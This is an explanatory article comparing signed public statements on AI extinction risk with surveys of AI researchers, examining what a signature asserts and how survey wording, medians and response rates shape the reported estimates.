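# Statements on AI extinction risk compared with surveys of AI researchers

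## Two sources of evidence about what AI researchers believe

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think the systems their field is building could one day cause human extinction, while others think the idea is close to fantasy. People outside the field learn how common these views are mainly from risk statements, which are short public texts about AI's dangers signed by named people, and from surveys, which tally researchers' private answers to questions.

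In 2023, public statements and surveys seemed to support different conclusions about what AI researchers believe. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

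Five months later the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, the largest survey of the field up to then. Respondents gave an extinction estimate, the probability that AI will cause human extinction or, where the question included it, severe disempowerment (a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future). The median estimate was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and describes "a wide range of views on almost every question".

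The May statement and the October survey don't obviously conflict, although researchers appeared alarmed and united in the first and fairly calm and divided in the second. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, or even 0.5%, might gladly sign the statement, while a colleague who puts it at 30% might refuse because the exercise looked like publicity for the companies involved. How the two results compare depends largely on how people produce each kind of evidence.

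### How a statement and a survey come about

An organiser drafts a risk statement and invites signatures from people who accept it. For the 2023 statement, staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This check establishes that the people listed did sign, but not how many others read the statement and declined, because nobody counts refusals. The release mentions that Meta's leaders had not signed, but a reader cannot tell whether they rejected the claim, did not want to be associated with the other signatories or had some other reason.

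The Center for AI Safety's web page for its *Statement on AI Risk* sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Bill Gates and a US congressman, so the number of names is not a count of AI researchers. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the gravest risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it. A list of prominent names can do that without measuring how opinion in the field is divided.

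For its survey, AI Impacts selected people who had published at six venues and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the invitation did not mention risk so that people with strong opinions about it would have less reason to take part or stay away. Respondents answered individually, without their names being published, and the organisers summarised the answers. AI Impacts chose the questions, whereas the organiser of a statement also chooses the answer, and people can only decide whether to endorse it.

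Both organisers had a prior interest in the subject. The Center for AI Safety exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran a rival survey from University College London, object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the AI Impacts survey series comes from an organisation focused on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

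The main surveys and statements came in this order:

- 2016: AI Impacts' first survey in the series.
- June to August 2022: the second survey, with 738 respondents.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety releases its sentence on extinction.
- October 2023: the third survey, with 2,778 respondents. Its results reached a journal in October 2025.
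- October 2025: signatories of the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence ask for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks.
- July 2026: in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of companies at the forefront of AI ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

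The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys listed, including the one conducted after the two public statements of 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. The published results therefore end with the 2023 survey, while the statements continue to 2026 and have shifted their focus from extinction towards the pace and control of AI development. Some of the difference between a 2023 median and a 2026 statement may be due to people changing their minds.

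### What the survey numbers mean

Suppose five researchers estimate the risk of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, which is 80 divided by 5, or 16%. Most of that comes from the 64% answer. If that researcher had answered 14% instead, the mean would drop to 6% and the median would still be 5%.

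The invented group resembles the real one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the extinction question that 1,321 respondents received in the 2023 survey. A newspaper could print either number as the researchers' view, though the mean is more than three times the median.

Dispersion is how far apart the answers are. Five researchers who answered 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% would have the same median as the first group, but their answers would barely differ. A common measure of dispersion is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is about 24 percentage points in the first group and less than one in the second. Among the 1,321 real respondents, it was 23 points, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

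Kauk also put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers were much closer together than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models are not independent experts, and Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls.

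The response rate is the share of invited people who take part. AI Impacts reports a rate of 15% for its 2023 survey. The rate depends on which responses are counted. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, whereas AI Impacts puts the same survey at 4%. The higher figure fits the 7,595 questionnaires that people started, and the lower one fits the 4,260 that the team kept for analysis.

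A low response rate leaves room for nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. Suppose half of the 1,000 invited researchers in the earlier example worry about extinction. If 100 of the worried and 50 of the unworried reply, the response rate is still 15%, but two thirds of the answers come from worried people. If 75 from each group reply, the rate is the same and the survey correctly shows an even split. Readers therefore can't tell from the response rate alone whether a survey is biased.

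AI Impacts separates people who never take part from people who start and then skip questions or quit. Quitting was rare in 2023, when about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The opinions of those who never took part are much harder to check.

Self-selection occurs when people enter a group because of the views they hold. One example is the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before the talk, using nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate beforehand was in the 40% to 60% range.

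That is roughly ten times the median among AI authors. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Still, the lecture audience is a poor guide to opinion at Harvard, let alone among AI researchers.

Everyone who signs a statement on AI extinction risk endorses its text, whether most of the field agrees with it or hardly anyone does. A long list of eminent signatories is therefore good evidence that the view has serious adherents, but estimating the share of researchers who hold it would require knowing who saw the statement and chose not to sign.

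### Three senses of "the experts agree"

When people say that experts agree about extinction from AI, they may mean that many experts hold the same belief. If the belief is a probability, the experts' estimates must be close together. Experts whose estimates range from 4% to 6% agree in this sense, unlike experts whose estimates range from 0% to 64%.

They may instead mean that many experts accept the same sentence in public. This is a weaker condition, because people with quite different beliefs can accept the same words. The Harvard audience also rated the Center for AI Safety's sentence, and 93% agreed with it before the talk. But 43% of the same people had put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% of the audience accepted the sentence with an estimate under 40%, and at least half accepted it with an estimate of 40% or more. A listener who knew that someone in that room agreed with the sentence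 would have learned rather little about that person's estimate.

A claim about what researchers believe may instead mean only that a summary number describes the group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the 2023 survey came out, headlines announced that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But every set of answers has a median, even when the people who gave them disagree strongly. In the first invented group, one researcher in five believes the median and no one believes the mean. Kauk has a similar worry about language models, which answer near 10% so uniformly that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

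Writers conflate these senses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is a significant threat that should be addressed. Its support includes the 2023 sentence, which shows agreement on wording, and the finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from machines that outperform people at every task. The other 62% gave less than 10%, so the finding is weak evidence of a shared estimate.

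The proposal claims only that the threat is significant, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can consistently agree. In the same survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". O'Donovan and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that surveys which ask for probabilities mask the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. The two teams can interpret the same 5% so differently partly because researchers can share a concern without agreeing on an estimate.

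### What would settle the question

It would be easy to tell whether the statements and the surveys reflect the same beliefs if someone could ask all the signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement for an extinction estimate and ask all the respondents to the 2023 survey whether they accept the statement. If the signatories' estimates had a median near 5% and a spread much like that of the respondents' estimates, and most respondents accepted the statement, then the two sources would be measuring the same body of opinion in different ways.

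The statement and the survey would reflect different views if the signatories mostly put the risk of extinction at around, say, 30%, or if most survey respondents rejected the statement. The signatories would then be more worried than most researchers in the field.

Most respondents might also accept the statement while giving estimates of the risk that range from zero to near certainty. They would then agree about priorities but not about the size of the risk. The statement and the survey would be compatible, since one person could sign the first and answer 5% in the second without contradiction. That compatibility would not show that researchers share a single view of the risk, though it is easy to read it that way.

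Kestin and Soares asked the same people both questions, which is the right way to run such a test, but a lecture audience is the wrong population. For AI researchers, the comparison has to rest on less direct evidence, starting with what a person commits to by signing.

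## What a signature on a risk statement asserts

The people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence places this task "alongside" other threats to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The statement is 22 words long, and signers could interpret most of its phrases in quite different ways.

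"Mitigating the risk" means reducing it. A signer accepts that there is some risk and that people can reduce it, but doesn't have to favour any particular way of doing so. A researcher who wants more technical safety work and one who wants governments to halt AI development can both sign.

"Extinction" is narrower than some outcomes in the 2023 survey, where certain questions also included severe disempowerment. "From AI" is much less specific. It could cover a system that acts against people on its own, or a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, thought the phrase implied an autonomous rogue system, and they objected that people who misuse AI are a more likely and earlier danger. The statement also gives no date, so a signer may have in mind the next five years or the next century.

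"Should be a global priority" is a judgement about what people ought to do. It depends on the probability of extinction, but also on the drawbacks of acting, the chance of success and the other problems that need attention. The signers call AI risk "a" priority, without saying how many others there are or how they rank. Lazar and colleagues reserve the term for the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They accepted that recent advances might have raised the chance of a future system wiping out humanity, but they weren't convinced that reducing this risk was a global priority.

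"Alongside" can mean that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, or that its risk is about as large as theirs. The Center for AI Safety used the second, stronger reading in its press release headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signed sentence doesn't require it. Even the stronger reading wouldn't imply any particular probability of extinction, since governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war largely because of disasters well short of extinction.

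The sentence is therefore a priority claim, meaning a claim that a problem deserves more attention or resources. It gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, so signers can disagree about these.

### Four possible signers

Imagine four AI researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 5%, 30% and 90%.

The researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% can sign sincerely if she thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction justifies a major effort, but not if she thinks so small a chance should rank well below malaria or climate change. At 5% that reasoning is easier to accept, and at 30% few people would hesitate, though the signer might wish for stronger wording. The researcher at 90% will probably find the sentence badly understated, but he still believes it. He would have reason to refuse if he thought that nothing could reduce the risk, or that such mild wording would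 make people complacent.

So all four could sign without misrepresenting their views, even though the highest estimate is 900 times the lowest. Any of them could also decline. Two researchers might both answer 5%, but one might sign while the other declines because they think the effort would do more good if directed at harms AI already causes. A reader can infer little more from a signature than that the signer's estimate is above zero.

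At least one person signed the statement without believing that AI poses an extinction risk. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, was surprised by the headlines that followed. Two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had focused on the comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he accepted. He considered spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

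One such case isn't enough to estimate how many other signatories read the sentence as he did. But if a specialist can sign a 22-word statement and miss its most alarming word, longer texts probably produce more mismatches between what people sign and what they think.

### Statements that ask for more

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. They also endorsed a long list of policies, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

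Signing the pause letter thus involves taking a position on the remedy, while signing the one-sentence statement does not. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 30% might refuse to sign the letter because a six-month pause looked useless. Another who puts the risk at zero might sign because the letter also covers the risks of propaganda and lost jobs, and its main text never uses the word "extinction".

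The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures on its open letter calling for a pause. By 31 March 2023, the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories first learned of it when someone asked them to sign.

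For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed the letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. Two of the signatories were the computer scientists Moshe Vardi, who "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

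They signed anyway, mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One hoped the letter would help companies justify being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, who works on machine learning in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the text and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed took part, so their findings don't show what share of all signatories felt this way. They do show that some well-informed people will sign a text while rejecting much of it. The participants also included James Koppel, who was extremely worried and argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind.

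The Future of Life Institute returned to a short text for its next major statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which it released on 22 October 2025. Signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

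"Broad scientific consensus" is a condition for lifting the prohibition, though a hurried reader could take it as a report that scientists agree about the danger. Signers assert that development should wait until scientists broadly agree it is safe, which implies that scientists don't agree on this yet. The prohibition stays in force as long as experts continue to disagree. The text doesn't specify how many scientists would make a consensus broad, or who would check whether it had been reached.

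Signatories also disagree about what they asked for. In the institute's launch announcement (republished in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The blogger thezvi, who also signed, thinks the risk of everyone dying must become very low, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). That threshold is his own, since the statement gives no number.

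Its signatories are a far more mixed group than AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and several actors. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon. An earlier count of 71,390 signatures included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute has since reported 134,015. People could have signed for reasons other than extinction, because the introduction also mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security.

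The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* all work for companies at the forefront of AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The introduction warns of a "real risk" that AI systems will advance faster than people's capacity to understand or control them, but it doesn't mention extinction.

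Signers hold that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the means of doing so don't yet exist. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and someone who hopes never to use the option can still want it to be available. News reports tended to overlook this distinction. For example, the headline of *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) refers to an "AI slowdown plan".

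The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore unlikely to put OpenAI employees at odds with their employer.

Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* added comments in a personal capacity that show how differently they understood the common text. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow it if humanity is to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google says that if AI really will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stresses the liberties of the free world. Gao's comment suggests a high estimate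 of extinction risk, while the other two could come from people with almost any estimate.

### Making private views public

The Center for AI Safety said that people found it hard to voice concerns about advanced AI's most severe risks, and that its one-sentence statement could help. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such concerns only in private. He thought that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". The organisers wrote in a forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in public without seeming extreme.

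This explains the aim of creating common knowledge, which comes up in connection with the 2023, 2025 and 2026 statements. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Suppose Ana and Ben work at rival AI companies, and each privately thinks that the industry should prepare to slow down. Neither will argue for it at work, because each believes the other company would race ahead. A mutual friend then tells each of them separately what the other thinks. Each now knows that the other agrees, but Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard about her views, so she can't be confident that he expects her company to cooperate.

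If Ana and Ben both sign a public page, each can see that the other has signed, each knows that the other can see this, and so on without end. Their agreement is now common knowledge, an idea that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. They can now plan around their shared view in a way that private agreement didn't allow.

A published survey wouldn't give Ana and Ben the same common knowledge. It might show that 60% of people in the industry favour preparing to slow down, but Ana still wouldn't know whether Ben was among them. However, she can't learn from the signed page how likely Ben thinks extinction is. The page makes only his support for the text common knowledge, and Schulman's phrase "possible need" fairly reflects how cautious that text is.

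Anonymous signatures don't fit this purpose well. A GitHub user's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous signatures add to the total, and a large total may encourage other people to speak. But colleagues can't tell who the anonymous signatories are, so Ana would learn nothing about Ben if he had signed anonymously.

### Believing a sentence and jointly accepting it

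Vardi signed the letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, so it would be odd to say that all the signatories believed it. Yet they endorsed it together, and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief helps explain how they could.

In philosophy, the summative account of group belief is the view that a group believes something if all or most of its members do. A survey measures group belief in this sense, since it adds up what individuals think. Gilbert (1987) argued in *Modelling collective belief* that people often mean something else when they say what a group believes, and proposed a model she called joint acceptance.

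Gilbert and Pilchman give an example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe meets Karen and, wanting to be pleasant, says "Lovely day!" Karen, wanting to be agreeable, says "Yes, indeed!" They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her remark seems correct whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather. Each has openly shown that they are willing to let this stand as their shared view, and on Gilbert's account that is enough to create a joint commitment.

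When Joe speaks as one of the pair, he shouldn't contradict the shared view without saying that the disagreement is his own. If he does, Karen may rebuke him. He also can't cancel the commitment alone, because it belongs to both of them.

Signing a risk statement partly resembles making a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Signatories openly put their names to a sentence, for reasons that may have little to do with how strongly they believe it. Those who want to add their own views often do so as individuals, as the commenters on the 2026 statement did. But most signatories of the pause letter never discussed it with one another, and Schneier disowned the central word of the 2023 sentence without asking anyone's permission. Many signatures are probably better understood as separate endorsements of the same words than as a joint commitment in Gilbert's full sense.

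A related distinction applies even to someone who signs alone. Several philosophers whom Gilbert and Pilchman discuss separate belief from acceptance. Belief responds to evidence, comes in degrees and isn't under a person's direct control. Acceptance is voluntary, serves a purpose in a particular setting and doesn't come in degrees. A trial lawyer may believe that her client is guilty and yet not accept it when she writes her closing argument. Gilbert and Pilchman deny that group belief is simply acceptance of this kind, but acceptance describes an individual signature fairly well. A researcher who is 5% confident that AI will cause extinction can report that number in the survey, but can only sign a statement or decline to sign it.

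Even where signers form a joint commitment, it doesn't extend to the whole field. In *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, Andersen (2017) uses a 1994 conference on ulcers, organised by the US National Institutes of Health, to consider how a scientific community could come to hold a view in Gilbert's sense. A planning committee picked 14 panel members for their expertise and neutrality. The panel heard 22 researchers with different points of view, took contributions from the audience and wrote a consensus statement in private. Probably not every panel member agreed with all of it. Andersen finds it plausible that such a statement expressed the view of the wider research community, but thinks such cases are rare.

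The organisers of the AI statements settled the text before they collected names, and no neutral panel heard from opponents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on the day of its release, so its signers' agreement did not commit him to it.

### Common ground and hidden disagreement

Critics can object that a text broad enough for everyone to sign hides the disagreements readers most need to know about. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines an earlier case, in which a group of scientists had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to weigh the advantages of consensus against accurately reporting how far they disagreed, and concerns about their credibility and authority affected how they weighed the two.

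Outsiders had to guess what the signers of the 2023 statement thought. Lazar and two colleagues supposed that most of them believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They argued that if signers really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Schneier, who signed the statement, agreed with their guess about the other signers. The guess may have been right in 2023, but the list of names could not confirm it.

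Hendrycks gave Roose a reasonable explanation for the statement's brevity. The organisers wanted to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or how to prevent them, he said, and a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. The Future of Life Institute similarly wrote in the FAQ for its much longer letter that some signatories disagreed with parts of the text, and that this was "OK" because full consensus on such difficult issues was unlikely.

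This reply succeeds if the statement is meant to show that people with different views share a concern. Their differences even make the shared concern more impressive. But the reply doesn't support citing the statement as evidence that the signers think extinction is likely or want the same policy. Readers can avoid that mistake by checking the wording, but the organisers haven't always helped them. The Center for AI Safety's web page describes signers as people who take some severe risks seriously. But its press release compared the risk in scale to nuclear war, and its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later described the statement as "acknowledging AI extinction risks", although Schneier signed it and acknowledges no such risk.

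*Pacing the Frontier* makes some of the disagreement visible by publishing signers' comments next to their names, but only 76 of the 1,171 signers, about one in 15, had left one. Organisers could also publish each signer's extinction estimate, though some people would surely refuse to sign on those terms.

### The missing denominator

Calculating what share of the field endorsed a statement requires knowing how many researchers considered it and could have signed, as well as how many did. Suppose all of the roughly 350 initial signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement had been AI researchers. The same list would represent about 88% of the researchers who considered the statement if there were 400 of them, but 5% if there were 7,000.

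The way the statement spread makes it hard to reconstruct how many people had the chance to sign it. Its organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, according to Roose. It then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed. Dividing the 350 signatories by the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts tried to contact for its survey would give less than 2%, but this would count everyone who had never heard of the statement as having refused to sign.

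The number of AI researchers who signed is also uncertain. The Center for AI Safety's longer list includes a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes. Counting only the people it labels "AI Scientists" doesn't quite solve the problem, since they include a director of marketing science at Meta. The list also puts the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind under "AI Scientists" but Altman under "Other Notable Figures". People added false names to the pause letter before its planned publication, and the Future of Life Institute had to improve its checks.

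The 2026 statement comes closest to allowing an estimate of what share of potential signers signed, because its signers work for a small number of companies. Of the 1,134 people on the list on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic supplied 47% of the names and Google 17%, although Google is a far larger company. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or the text may have circulated more widely there, and much of Google's staff doesn't work on AI. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many people in relevant jobs at each company had seen the text. Even then, the result would describe company employees, including executives and strategists, and would leave out most academic researchers.

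A few opponents of the 2023 statement publicly explained why they disagreed. In the week after its release, the education company DeepLearning.AI published a letter to its readers titled *Existential Risk?*. The writer respected some of the signatories but did not understand their fear. A list of supporters doesn't record such disagreement, and most people who disagree don't publish a letter about it.

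A growing total also does not show that a view is spreading. Willison (2026) noted that *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, less than a week after its publication. Some people may have changed their minds in those few days, but more likely the news reached more of those who already agreed. Adding up the totals of different statements would be more misleading, because some people sign more than one. At least seven of the first 20 names on the 2026 page, including Schulman and Amodei, were already on the 2023 list.

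## How the 2023 survey measured extinction estimates

AI Impacts, unlike the organisers of a risk statement, knows whom it invited to its October 2023 survey, how many answered and which questions each person received. It invited researchers who had published in 2022 in any of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a list of conference authors is a fair starting point for a survey of the field.

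Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing.

To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The paid group's response rate was substantially higher, so the team extended the offer to everyone and let them give the money to charity instead. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was a good reason to take part whether or not someone cared about AI risk. The invited researchers also received an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

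The invitation didn't mention risk, but it gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. A curious recipient could have worked out what some of the questions would be about.

Software gave each respondent a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team word the same question differently for different people. Because the versions were assigned at random, the groups that saw them should have held similar views on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely cause.

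AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered a general question that gave extinction as an example, and that 95% answered one of three more specific versions. Because the responses were split among these versions, only a few hundred people answered any particular one, and some readers have wrongly assumed that the rest skipped the question.

### The four questions

For the general question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

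Near the end of the survey, each person received one of the three specific questions. All three began "What probability do you put on" and concerned the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they specified, and only one had a time limit. None was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
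|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or severe disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

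The shares in the last column for the three specific questions must include people who answered exactly 10%, at least for the question about human inability to control AI and presumably for the others. Grace and colleagues describe these shares as people who gave "at least" 10% in some places and "greater than" 10% in another. The two descriptions could give quite different shares, because many people probably typed exactly 10%. If 51% of respondents had given more than 10% on the question about inability to control AI, the median would also have been more than 10%, but the reported median is 10%.

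The means show how much the form of a question can matter. Almost everyone answered both the general question and one of the specific ones, and their mean answer was 9% on the general question but roughly 17% on the specific questions taken together. One might have expected the general question to have the higher mean, because "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction and severe disempowerment, and because respondents had to assume that very powerful machines would exist.

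A likely explanation is that people who must divide 100% among five futures think harder about the four without a catastrophe than people who fill in a single box for the probability of extinction. The order may also have mattered, since the specific questions came at the end, after some respondents had rated a list of other dangers. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Grace and colleagues consider the answers close because most of the medians match, but a journalist could still report an average of either 9% or 16.2% from the same survey.

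### A higher estimate for a narrower risk

The loss-of-control question covers only some of the catastrophes in the broader question about AI advances. The broader question would also cover human extinction if, for example, a terrorist group caused it with a pathogen designed by an obedient AI system. Someone who answered both questions consistently therefore couldn't give the narrower one a higher probability.

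Yet the narrower question, about loss of control, drew a median of 10%, against 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it might have sent more of the worried people to the loss-of-control question. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with groups of this size and spread, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Grace and colleagues found the same two medians in the 2022 survey, although only 149 people answered the broader question and 162 the narrower one.

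The difference in wording is a better explanation. Psychologists have found in other settings that people often judge a detailed story more probable than the bare event. The question about "human inability to control" AI describes a way extinction could happen, while respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves. AI Impacts has not shown that this is what happened, but because respondents were randomly assigned to questions, the difference in their answers is hard to explain without some effect of wording.

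The gap between the medians also looks larger than the difference in opinion behind it. People favor round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% on the broader question and 51% on the narrower one. Only the second share was over half, so the median was 5% on the broader question and 10% on the narrower one.

Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, though the two achievements sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues conclude that even a large group's combined answers may be a poor guide to what will happen. A comparison with the risk statements depends less on the accuracy of the forecasts than on whether the numbers express what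 respondents believe.

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the size of existential risks from AI. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Perhaps AI researchers who write 5% also mean "very unlikely" and would accept a far smaller number if someone suggested it.

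Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that respondents who answered 5% really meant a tiny probability. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher estimates than the others, although they presumably had more practice thinking about improbable events.

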